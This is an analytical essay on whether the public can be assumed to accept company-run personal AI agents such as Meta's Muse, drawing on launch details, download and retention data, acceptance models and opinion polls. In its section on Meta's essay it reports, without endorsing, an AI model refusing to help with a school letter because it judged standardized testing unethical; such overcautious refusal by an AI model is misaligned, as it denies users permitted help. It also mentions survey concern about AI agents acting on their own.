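# Can public acceptance of company-controlled personal superintelligence be assumed?

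## The proposal and the argument that people will accept it

Personal superintelligence is Mark Zuckerberg's name for AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks and gives each person an agent that serves their goals. Zuckerberg runs Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025) describes the older term "superintelligence" as vague, usually meaning AI vastly better than humans in virtually every domain, including social skills. The word "personal" refers to who gets such a system and who directs it.

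An agent here means an AI system that can take actions as well as answer questions. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives email as an example. A chatbot can help word a reply to a coworker, while an agent can in theory read the coworker's message, work out what its user might want to say, and send the reply. A personal agent handles such tasks across someone's whole life, so it needs access to their calendar, messages, accounts and sometimes money.

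Meta and its rivals build these agents, run them on computers they control, and update them. The plan therefore depends on public acceptance as much as on engineering. Billions of people have to use the agents, trust them with their affairs, and tolerate a company's control over them. Can a company assume they will?

### From a letter to a product

The phrase goes back to Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter that Zuckerberg published on 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was now in sight and that the open question was what to use it for. He claimed that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output", while Meta wanted to put the power in people's hands. He expected glasses that see and hear what their wearer does to become the main computing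 device. He wrote very little about how Meta would get people to want any of this, beyond remarking that the company can deliver new technology to billions of people through its products.

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer essay dated 10 August 2026, followed a year later. In it, Zuckerberg promised everyone an agent that works around the clock on their relationships, health, career, finances and home. He wrote that his own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter, then orders the ingredients.

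Billions of people would have access to free versions. Those who want more computing power would pay through what Zuckerberg calls a dynamic auction, which he says will guarantee the lowest possible price and steer capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. (That second claim needs some care. An auction steers capacity to whoever bids most, and people differ in what they can afford to bid.)

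He also promised a fully private mode in which not even Meta could see a user's information or give anyone else access to it. He compared it to WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that the company cannot read them.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals it is supposed to pursue. Zuckerberg thinks most laboratories use it to enforce one central set of values. He gave the example of a model that refused to help with a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. Meta's agents would pursue the user's goals, within "important legal and safety boundaries". He expects safety in general to come from a balance of power, with superintelligence spread so widely that people and institutions keep one another in check.

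Four weeks after the essay, Meta released a first version, called Muse. The launch post, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes an agent that people message in its own app or in WhatsApp. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It remembers details the user mentioned only once and makes suggestions unprompted. It asks before it sends an email or buys something. At launch, Meta offered it only in the United States, to people aged 18 and over. Most uses were free, and people who wanted more could subscribe. The launch did not include the private mode, but Meta promised a version later in the year that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

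### Meta is not alone

When the essay came out, Meta stood apart for its emphasis on the home. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, contrasted this with the focus on office work in agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The contrast was fair in August but has weakened since.

Google introduced its agent as Gemini Spark in May 2026. In November it renamed the agent Tasks and made it free in the United States, according to Europa Press's *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026). The agent can shop, call businesses and manage a person's day, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*.

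OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe its agents, called dots, as always on, each with its own computer in the cloud. A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do on its own. The rollout began on 29 September with adults on some of the more expensive plans. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees OpenAI's core product, told the Financial Times that the company wants to build a personal agent that helps "across everything in your life", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*.

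Anthropic has taken a narrower approach. *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced a proactive agent for professionals and small business owners, open by waitlist from 21 October to paying subscribers in the United States. Duet watches its user's connected apps, sends a brief each morning, and checks with the user before acting on their behalf. Even so, the distinction between work and personal use is becoming less clear. In October OpenAI let free users in the United States connect their financial accounts to ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record a similar feature for paying American customers in November.

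### What the company controls

Someone who hires a human assistant can keep the filing cabinet if the assistant leaves. A personal agent of the kind on offer leaves much more with the supplier:

- **The model.** Muse runs on Muse Spark and dots run on GPT-6 Astra. Whatever habits and refusals Meta or OpenAI trained into those models come with the agent.
- **Computing power.** The agent works on machines that the company provides, and the company decides how much work a subscription buys. In September OpenAI told subscribers to its $200 plan that it would cut their allowance for some agent work. A month later it cancelled the cut.
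- **Stored data.** A Muse user's data and login details sit on a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer, in the cloud that Meta runs, as Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explained. Users can disconnect a service or tell Muse to forget something.
- **Defaults.** Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions train its models. Those who never look for the setting stay in.
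- **Prices.** For the first month, work by dots did not count against a subscriber's allowance. OpenAI said it would share the terms afterwards, so the first users took up a dot without knowing what keeping it would cost.
- **Updates.** In May 2026 OpenAI replaced the model that ChatGPT uses by default. Paying users could keep the previous one for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).
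- **Availability and withdrawal.** When Google widened access to its agent in July, it left out the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria, as Sharma (2026) noted in *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*. In January Anthropic removed two older models from its Claude app.

A company does not always decide alone whether to shut off a model. Anthropic suspended its two most advanced models on 12 June 2026 and restored them on 1 July. The US Commerce Department had used export controls to force the withdrawal, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Users whose work depended on those models lost access just as they would have if Anthropic had chosen to withdraw them.

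Meta's private mode would loosen its control over one item on the list, the stored data. Meta could not read data locked with a key that only the user holds, but it would still choose the model, set the price and be able to end the service. An open model gives users more control. On the day of the essay, Meta also announced Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Somebody who has downloaded such a model can keep it unchanged, whatever Meta does next. But the agent that Meta designed for billions of people is Muse, which runs in Meta's cloud.

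### Using, accepting and putting up with

Much of the disagreement about whether people "accept" AI comes from running several things together. A car park is enough to separate them.

Suppose a town replaces the coin machines in its only central car park with one company's phone app. Soon every driver who parks there uses the app. This is adoption, which means that people start using a product and keep using it, whatever they think of it. One driver accepts the app because she finds it convenient and its terms fair, and she would be content to see it stay. Another dislikes having a company log where he parks, but he pays through the app every morning because the alternative is a long walk to work. He is resigned to it, meaning that he goes along with something he objects to because refusing seems useless or too difficult. The company's records don't distinguish between the two drivers.

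A third resident has no car and has never opened the app, but she votes in council elections, and she may think that a town should not hand its parking to a single firm. User acceptance covers only the drivers' views, while public acceptance also includes hers. If enough residents like her vote for a council that brings back the machines, the app will be replaced, however many drivers have installed it.

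Personal agents will put many people in her position, and some of them will have more at stake than she does. Meta advertises that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends dinner invitations. Those friends are bystanders. The agent holds facts about them, perhaps about their health or religion, though they may never have agreed to any terms.

### The argument in five premises

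The case for taking acceptance for granted runs as follows.

1. Uptake will be wide. Billions of people will start to use personal agents and will keep using them.
2. Wide uptake amounts to acceptance. People who go on using an agent have shown that they are content with it and with its terms.
3. Distrust of the companies and worry about privacy will not keep people from handing over what the agent needs.
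4. Acceptance of today's agents will carry over to far more capable ones, and to company control of them.
5. Objectors will come round or be unable to stop it.

Therefore a company can build personal superintelligence on the assumption that the public will have it.

Companies seldom state this argument in full. This reconstruction is based partly on what executives say and partly on what must be true for their plans to work. The third premise supports the first, because an agent cannot answer someone's mail without access to it, and people who withhold everything will find little use for an agent. The second is needed to get from the number of users to a claim about what those users want. The fourth extends that claim into the future, from an agent that asks before each purchase to one that outthinks its owner. The fifth covers everyone the other four leave out.

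The fifth premise is that objectors will either change their minds about the agents or fail to stop them. Only the first outcome would mean that the public has accepted the agents. In the second, a company can count only on resignation. That may be enough for a business plan, but it is weaker than the acceptance the argument is meant to establish. It is also less stable, since people who have given up resisting may start again when they see a chance of winning.

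Zuckerberg himself asserts only the first premise of this argument, more or less. In its essay, Meta promises free versions for billions of people and observes that people always want the most advanced models. Still, he treats mass use as something Meta has to work for. Others doubt that the demand exists. Sherry Turkle, who founded MIT's Initiative on Technology and Self, told Osmonbekov that the plan would have people delegate things that others savor, and that most parents want more time with their children, not an AI to take over that time. Her objection would apply even if Meta protected privacy perfectly.

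He also holds a view close to the second premise, and in one respect stronger. He reasons that if billions of people use and scrutinize these agents, then the alignment problem will have been solved for individuals.

Zuckerberg, the best-known advocate of personal superintelligence, rejects the third premise, that distrust is harmless. He argued in the Meta essay that nobody will take up an agent without trusting it with private matters, and the private mode is meant to earn that trust. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* made a similar point more critically, arguing that a company with Meta's history has to earn consent. Yet Meta released Muse before the private mode was ready, so early users had to hand over their data on the older terms. To that extent, the launch depended on the premise that Zuckerberg rejects.

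The fourth of the five premises gets the least argument. Meta calls Muse "a first step" towards personal superintelligence, assuming that people who let an agent book a flight will also accept the later steps. In the essay, Zuckerberg warns mostly about a few institutions keeping superintelligence for themselves. He writes much less about the control a company has over the people it supplies, apart from describing the private mode and a new power for Meta's board to approve the safety criteria for releasing models.

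He supports the fifth premise with history, arguing that every great advance brought a fear that people would be left behind and that humanity came out ahead every time. Those outcomes don't show whether the people who objected ever changed their minds. He also doesn't say that objectors will be powerless, and much of the Meta essay reads as if he thinks they could succeed. He warns that any policy that delays American models, even by a month, could endanger the country's lead. He offers jobs, investment in schools and a dedicated fund (which The Next Web put at $1 billion) to the towns where Meta builds data centers, and he says that places where Meta invests for the long term are more supportive of development. Meta would have less reason to make these offers if it were sure the towns would consent.

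## How many people use company-run assistants, and why others do not

The first premise requires billions of people to start using personal agents and keep using them. Companies have offered such agents only for months, so the longest record comes from chatbots, which the same companies run. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and that 24% use one every day.

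ChatGPT has the highest reported use at 44%, followed by Google's Gemini (24%), Microsoft's Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%), Claude (6%) and Character.ai (3%). Meta put its chatbot inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where a large share of Americans could try it any day, but most of them don't report using it. This is evidence that wide availability doesn't guarantee use, though some people probably use Meta AI through a search bar without thinking of it as a chatbot.

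People use chatbots mostly to look things up (42% of adults) and for work (38% of those with jobs). They are less likely to use them for the personal matters that Zuckerberg wants agents to handle. One adult in five uses a chatbot for medical advice, and as many for diet and fitness, but only one in ten for emotional support. Three in ten adults think chatbots help their productivity. Only 6% think chatbots help their relationships, and 7% think chatbots harm them. This is good evidence that people will use AI to find things out and get work done, but weaker evidence that they want help with running a family.

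### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys put American use of AI higher than 49%, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's opinion of AI.

Estimates of how many people use AI depend partly on how the question is worded. Until 2026, Pew asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot. It now reports whether they ever *use* one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so actual growth since 2024 may exceed the reported 16 points. Estimates also depend on which products count. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so a pollster who counted that as using AI would get at least 60%. Counting only daily users roughly halves the figure for chatbots, from the 49% who ever use one to 24%.

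Estimates also differ because surveys sample different age groups. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the same Pew survey, 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with only 23% of those aged 65 and over. Leaving out the older group, which makes up a little under a quarter of American adults, raises Pew's 49% to roughly 56%. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey only people aged 18 to 64, online, and ask about generative AI of every kind. They found that about 55% used it in August 2025, half a year before Pew's survey.

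### Muse as a test of demand

Chatbot usage figures can't establish whether people want software that acts for them, but Muse is a more direct test. Meta made it free for most tasks and promoted it to people who already used its other apps, so low use would have been hard to blame on price or lack of awareness.

Three days after Meta’s Muse assistant launched on 8 September, Sunil (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch* that it had passed 83,000 US iOS downloads, a modest count for an app backed by Meta. The US total had passed 5 million by the end of the month, which Mendes (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days*, attributed to the app's popularity and a massive advertising push. *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (Ammon News, 2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, cites Sensor Tower's estimate of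 10.2 million US downloads just after the 40-day mark. Only 11 other apps had passed 10 million that fast since Sensor Tower began tracking downloads in 2015, and most of those were games.

ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days. Comparing Muse's downloads with this figure overstates Muse's relative popularity, because OpenAI released the ChatGPT app only for iPhones in May 2023, when people had already been using the ChatGPT website for half a year.

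Meta also spent heavily on advertising Muse. Sensor Tower estimated that the app took up 39% of Meta's advertising spending in October, up from 23% in September. 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a Japanese blog post, specifies that this is U.S. spending. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) cautions that these shares can't be converted into a dollar amount. Meta could also promote Muse within its own apps, which average 3.64 billion daily users worldwide, according to Veiga's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026).

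The download count measures how many people Meta can persuade to try an agent through heavy advertising, but advertising can't make them keep using it. The count is still relevant to the premise because Meta will also own Facebook and Instagram next year.

Retention, the share of people who come back a given time after installing an app, is the better measure here. Sensor Tower found that 30% of Muse's US users returned after seven days and 23% after fourteen. The averages for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were 19% and 16%. Heavy advertising usually lowers retention by bringing in people with only a passing interest, so Muse did well to beat its rivals. Even so, about three in four people who installed it did not come back on the fourteenth day. Some of them may use an agent only occasionally, such as when they have a trip to book, and some may message Muse through WhatsApp instead.

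On 21 October, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's Muse. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it daily. An abridged Chinese translation of the call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), says instead that about 25% use it *on any given day*. That could be a different quarter each day, which would mean more regular users, each less attached to the agent. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200, so at least some people want an agent to do things as well as talk.

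Zuckerberg also claims, in the translation, that Muse's retention is more than twice what Threads, Meta's rival to X, had at the start. That is a low bar, because most of the people who rushed to Threads in July 2023 had stopped opening it daily within weeks. But Threads recovered, and Zuckerberg told the same analysts that it now has more monthly users than X, so early retention may not predict how Muse will do either.

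### From downloads to a share of the public

Within weeks of the launch, more than 4 million people were using Muse in some way each week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. The table below assumes the United States has about 270 million adults and, generously, counts every Muse user as one of them.

| Group | Number | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
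| Downloads in the US by about 20 October | 10.2 million | 3.8% |
| People who set up Muse (US and Canada) | over 10 million | about 3.7% |
| Weekly users, some weeks after launch | over 4 million | about 1.5% |
| Daily users on 16 October | 2.5 million | 0.9% |
| For comparison: daily users of any chatbot, February | about 65 million | 24% |

Setting up an account takes a little more effort than downloading an app, so it is better evidence of curiosity, but someone can do both and never return.

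Of the 4 million people in the weekly figure, only a little over 3 million gave Muse a prompt. The others may have read a suggestion that Muse sent them unasked, or left it working on an earlier request. People use a chatbot by typing or talking to it, but an agent can keep working after its user closes the app, so Meta has some choice about what to count as use.

Of the four figures for Muse, the daily one is the most reliable, because Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.5 million matches Meta's count (a quarter of just over 10 million). But it probably overstates how far Muse has become a habit. About half of the downloads came after the end of September, so on 16 October many daily users were still in their first two weeks, when people are keenest on a new app. However, daily use was growing by 15% a week, and Zuckerberg told analysts that early users become more likely to stay the longer they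 have had Muse.

Muse reached less than 1% of adults in less than six weeks, which is a respectable start but far from mass adoption. For every American who uses Muse daily, about 26 use a chatbot daily. Muse would have to grow 400-fold to reach a billion daily users, and Zuckerberg talks of billions. Computing power, as well as demand, limits its growth. Zuckerberg conceded on the call that Muse uses a lot of it, but he expects to make Muse ten times more efficient within a year, and Meta is building capacity for more than a billion users over the next few years.

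Meta launched its Muse agent in the United Kingdom in late November and announced its arrival in the European Union on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reports that adults there can use it on phones and on the web, on much the same terms as Americans. The EU has about 450 million people, roughly as many as the United States, Canada and Britain together, so the launch about doubled the population Muse can reach. It will take some months to see whether Europeans download it at the American rate and keep using it.

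### What predicts uptake

Researchers have been trying to predict who will take up new software since the 1980s, when companies kept buying systems that their staff avoided. The best-known answer is the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis set out in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989). In the model, two main beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, and the intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is how far they believe the system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. Ease also has an indirect effect, since a system that takes less effort is more useful.

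Davis measured perceived usefulness and ease of use with six statements each, such as that the system would let the respondent finish tasks more quickly, which people rated on a seven-point scale from likely to unlikely. He surveyed 112 employees at an IBM laboratory in Toronto, who rated an email system and a text editor, and 40 business students who had just tried two graphics programs. Among the employees, usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much they reported using the system, and ease of use at 0.45. Squaring these correlations shows that usefulness accounted for about 40% of the differences in reported use between people, and ease of use for about 20%. When Davis put both variables into one regression, ease of use lost most of its effect. People will put up with an awkward system if it does something they need, but ease of use won't get them to use a system that does nothing for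 them.

That result favors Meta and its rivals, because a more capable agent should be more useful. However, what people say they will do with a product they barely know is a weak guide to whether they will use it. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis, Richard Bagozzi and Paul Warshaw followed 107 business students who had access to a word processor. The intentions students stated after a one-hour introduction correlated at only 0.35 with their use of the program 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12% of the variation in use.

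By 2003 there were at least eight competing models. Viswanath Venkatesh, Michael Morris, Gordon Davis and Fred Davis merged them in *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003) into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, or UTAUT. It has four main variables:

- **Performance expectancy** is close to Davis's usefulness.
- **Effort expectancy** is close to his ease of use.
- **Social influence** is how far someone believes that people who matter to them think they should use the system.
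- **Facilitating conditions** are the equipment, knowledge and support that a person has for using it.

How much each factor matters depends on age, gender, experience and whether use is voluntary. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the theory on staff at four organizations that were introducing new software, using questionnaires over six months and system logs of actual use. UTAUT accounted for about 70% of the differences in people's intentions, against 17% to 53% for the eight older models, and for about half of the differences in use. Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu later added enjoyment, value for money and habit in a version for consumers, which they tested on 1,512 mobile internet users in Hong Kong. It accounted for 74% of the differences in intentions and 52% of the differences in use. The figures for intentions are probably somewhat too high, since people report their beliefs and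 intentions on the same form and like to be consistent.

"Acceptance" in these names means adoption, which is intending to use something and then using it. The driver who resents the parking app but pays through it every morning would count as accepting it, so even if UTAUT predicted adoption perfectly, that would not be evidence for or against the second premise.

The models also fit agents poorly in other ways. Venkatesh and colleagues could measure use by the time staff spent on a system, but an agent that rebooks a flight overnight takes up none of its user's time. Neither model includes a question about how much to let the agent do, which is the decision that matters. In defining usefulness, Davis also assumed that people do the task themselves and want to do it better. His definition doesn't account for Turkle's objection that people savor some of the things an agent would take over.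 A father could rate Muse as excellent at planning a birthday party and still want to plan it himself.

The original technology acceptance models also did not cover what happens when a product makes a mistake with someone's money or messages. The IBM employees had no reason to wonder whether their text editor might start serving someone else's interests. Other researchers later added trust to the models, as David Gefen, Elena Karahanna and Detmar Straub did for online shopping in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping* (2003).

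### Which reasons a better product would remove

Pew asked the 51% of adults who never use chatbots about five possible reasons.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest in them | 60% | 23% | 83% |
| Worry about what happens to personal information | 54% | 24% | 79% |
| Doubt that the answers are accurate | 45% | 30% | 76% |
| Not knowing how | 29% | 26% | 55% |
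| Fear of other people's judgment | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Most of these reasons fit the models. Lack of interest and doubts about accuracy resemble low expected usefulness, not knowing how to use an assistant is a matter of effort, and fear of judgment is a form of social influence. But 79% of non-users worry about their personal information, a concern that has no counterpart in either Davis's model or the original UTAUT.

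A better product would help most with doubts about accuracy and lack of know-how. Models make fewer mistakes than they used to, and people can message an agent in WhatsApp without learning a new skill. But non-users don't see the improvement in accuracy, so they may go on judging chatbots by errors they read about two years ago.

Better engineering can only partly reduce worries about privacy. Meta's promised private mode would ease some of them if people believe Meta's description of how it works. But a more capable agent also needs more access, so someone who won't tell a chatbot about a rash has more to worry about from an agent that reads emails from their clinic.

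Lack of interest is the hardest reason to interpret. Some people may find chatbots pointless but welcome an agent that deals with their insurance company. Others may like their lives as they are. Zuckerberg has some evidence that better models increase use, but only among people who were already using Meta's AI products. He told analysts that Muse Wonder, Meta's newest and strongest model, had raised activity and retention, and that time per person on Meta AI had doubled since its new models began to arrive in April.

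The reasons also overlap a great deal. Since 83%, 79% and 76% of non-users gave the top three, at least 38% must have given all three, and fixing one would leave those people with the other two. At most 17% of non-users, or about 9% of American adults, did not mention lack of interest. That is roughly the most a company could gain by solving every other problem on the list without making anyone more interested. If only major reasons count, the figure rises to about 20%.

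Non-users' predictions point to a similar range. In Pew's survey, 67% of them said they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. If everyone in the second group started and nobody else did, use would rise by about 11 points, to 60% of adults by early 2027. That is close to the yearly pace since 2024, though the example of Davis's students cautions against relying too heavily on stated intentions. Sixty percent would be wide uptake, and a company can reach billions of users worldwide without winning over everyone. But about 100 million American adults would still use neither chatbots nor agents, and they could vote on policies that affect both.

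## What people say about AI and superintelligence in surveys

Every year Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned. By June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults, that share had risen to 52%, and the share who were more excited had halved from 18% to 9%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). (In 2021 Pew gave a definition first and spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs", so the earliest figure isn't perfectly comparable.)

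Americans' concern about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as chatbots became widely known, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In the last two years, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third to half. Chatbot use has spread despite this concern and has not reduced it overall.

In February 2026 Pew asked what impact AI would have over the next 20 years. Gottfried and colleagues report that 40% of adults expected a negative impact on society, 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected both equally, and 13% were unsure. When asked about their own lives, 31% expected a negative impact and 23% a positive one, a gap of 8 points compared with 24 for society. Someone deciding whether to install an agent probably thinks mostly about her own life, while someone deciding how to vote may think more about society. If so, this pessimism is a bigger problem for a company's political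 support than for its sales.

In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% said too fast, 8% too slow and a quarter about right. Heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown earlier that month, yet the share who said too fast was almost the same as in February. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

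In a May 2026 survey of 3,270 adults by Gallup and Bentley University, 39% thought AI does more harm than good and only 9% thought it does more good, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). The share who thought it does more harm had fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before rising again. Pew's question showed hardly any of that decline, which is a reason not to read much into changes of a few points in either series. Most of Gallup's respondents (79%) also expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next decade.

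### What the wording does

Some of the differences between these results come from the answer options respondents were given. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, compared five American surveys that had asked about AI in different ways. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, and left out online panels that anyone can join.

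The table below gives four questions of this kind. Two come from other waves of the surveys Roser used: Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from February and March.

| Survey (2026) | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
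| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Impact on the US over the next 10 years | 42% | 32% | 17% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | More harm or more good in day-to-day life | 53% | not offered | 34% |

Negative answers outnumber positive ones in every row, which is Roser's main conclusion. But the size of the lead depends heavily on whether the question offers a middle option. Gallup's and Quinnipiac's questions are similar enough for a rough comparison. Without a middle answer, the share choosing harm is 14 points higher and the share choosing good is 25 points higher, so ambivalent people who have to pick a side seem to choose good more often than harm. A company could fairly claim that about a third of Americans, rather than a tenth, see AI as a net benefit.

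It would be harder to claim that many people are enthusiastic about AI. Roser also cites an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults, in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

A different question format can even reverse the balance of opinion. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% of Americans agree that the use of AI in science and technology will improve the average person's life, and 34.9% agree that it will do the opposite. Mentioning science probably makes answers more positive, since people have high hopes for AI there. Respondents could also agree with both positive and negative statements. At least a fifth did so when asked about unintended outcomes, since 69.5% agreed that AI would have harmful ones and 51.7% that it would have valuable ones.

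### Where opinion is warmer

American opinion of AI can improve quickly. In a September 2026 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, 42% of respondents viewed AI favorably and 51% did not. At the start of October, 46% did and 45% did not, according to the project's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

Part of this may be noise, because two polls of 1,000 people (a common size) can differ by 4 points by chance. The drop in unfavorable views is a little too large for that, but it looks more like a recovery from a bad month than new enthusiasm. Among Republicans, favorable views led unfavorable ones by 17 points in December 2025, trailed by 1 point in September, amid public warnings from the industry, and led by 15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, favorable views went from a 10-point lead to a 10-point deficit and back to a 12-point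 lead over the same period. President Trump, who told technology companies at a summit that they should regulate themselves, may have helped bring Republicans back.

People in many other countries view AI more favorably than Americans do. In the Ipsos AI Monitor 2026, which covers 32 countries, 35% of Americans called AI's impact on society today negative and 10% called it positive. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026) adds that Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse, and that people in Canada, Australia and Britain had similar views. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI. Earlier international polling in *Public Opinion*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI report, put Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic. Worldwide, the share of people who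 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while 52% said such products made them nervous.

This is good evidence for a plan to serve billions of users, since most of the world's people live in Asia. But Ipsos interviews people online, and in countries such as Indonesia, members of online panels tend to be richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. Indonesians also cannot vote in the elections that decide what Meta may build in the United States.

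### Superintelligence

Most of these questions are about AI in general, which many respondents probably take to mean chatbots. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI since 2023, paid for a survey about systems that surpass people. The consultancy Bryson Gillette ran it online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, reaching 2,000 American adults by text message and through a panel.

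Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read first. The description defined superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks" and gave examples, such as making scientific discoveries and outmaneuvering human organizations. Respondents also read that many researchers think such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

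After reading this, 30% of respondents thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and about 34% thought that developers should wait for proof that it is safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) leads with the combined 64% and compares it with the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". That comparison leaves out people who would let companies proceed through their normal business processes. Even with them included, only 16% were comfortable with building superhuman AI. In separate questions, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause.

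The survey's description of superintelligence covered military campaigns, global shipping and machines that improve themselves, but not an agent that works for the respondent. Zuckerberg is betting that people will see superintelligence differently when it is their own, and these answers can't show whether he is right.

In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,202 adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" It found that 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*, 2026).

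The resulting figure of 73% needs careful interpretation, because it takes little to be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen. The American magazine The Argument asked a more demanding question when it polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Opinion may have changed over the summer, but the wording probably accounts for most of the gap. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can be very concerned about it and still think it unlikely.

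Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do. Given four options, 47% of respondents said companies should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a poll from the same month, also describes a public that wants to slow AI without stopping it. Asked by Quinnipiac to choose between two dangers, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

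### How firm the answers are

Most people have never had to decide what they think about superhuman AI. The political scientist Philip Converse studied how people answer questions they haven't thought much about, using interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people's answers changed almost at random from one interview to the next. Converse called these answers non-attitudes because he concluded that the people who gave them had no real opinion and had made one up on the spot.

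At least one result in the Bryson Gillette survey seems to reflect confusing wording. When the firm presented the potential extinction of humanity as a reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% called it a good reason and 23% a bad one. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans see extinction as no objection, so many of them probably misread "bad reason not to" and meant that extinction would be bad.

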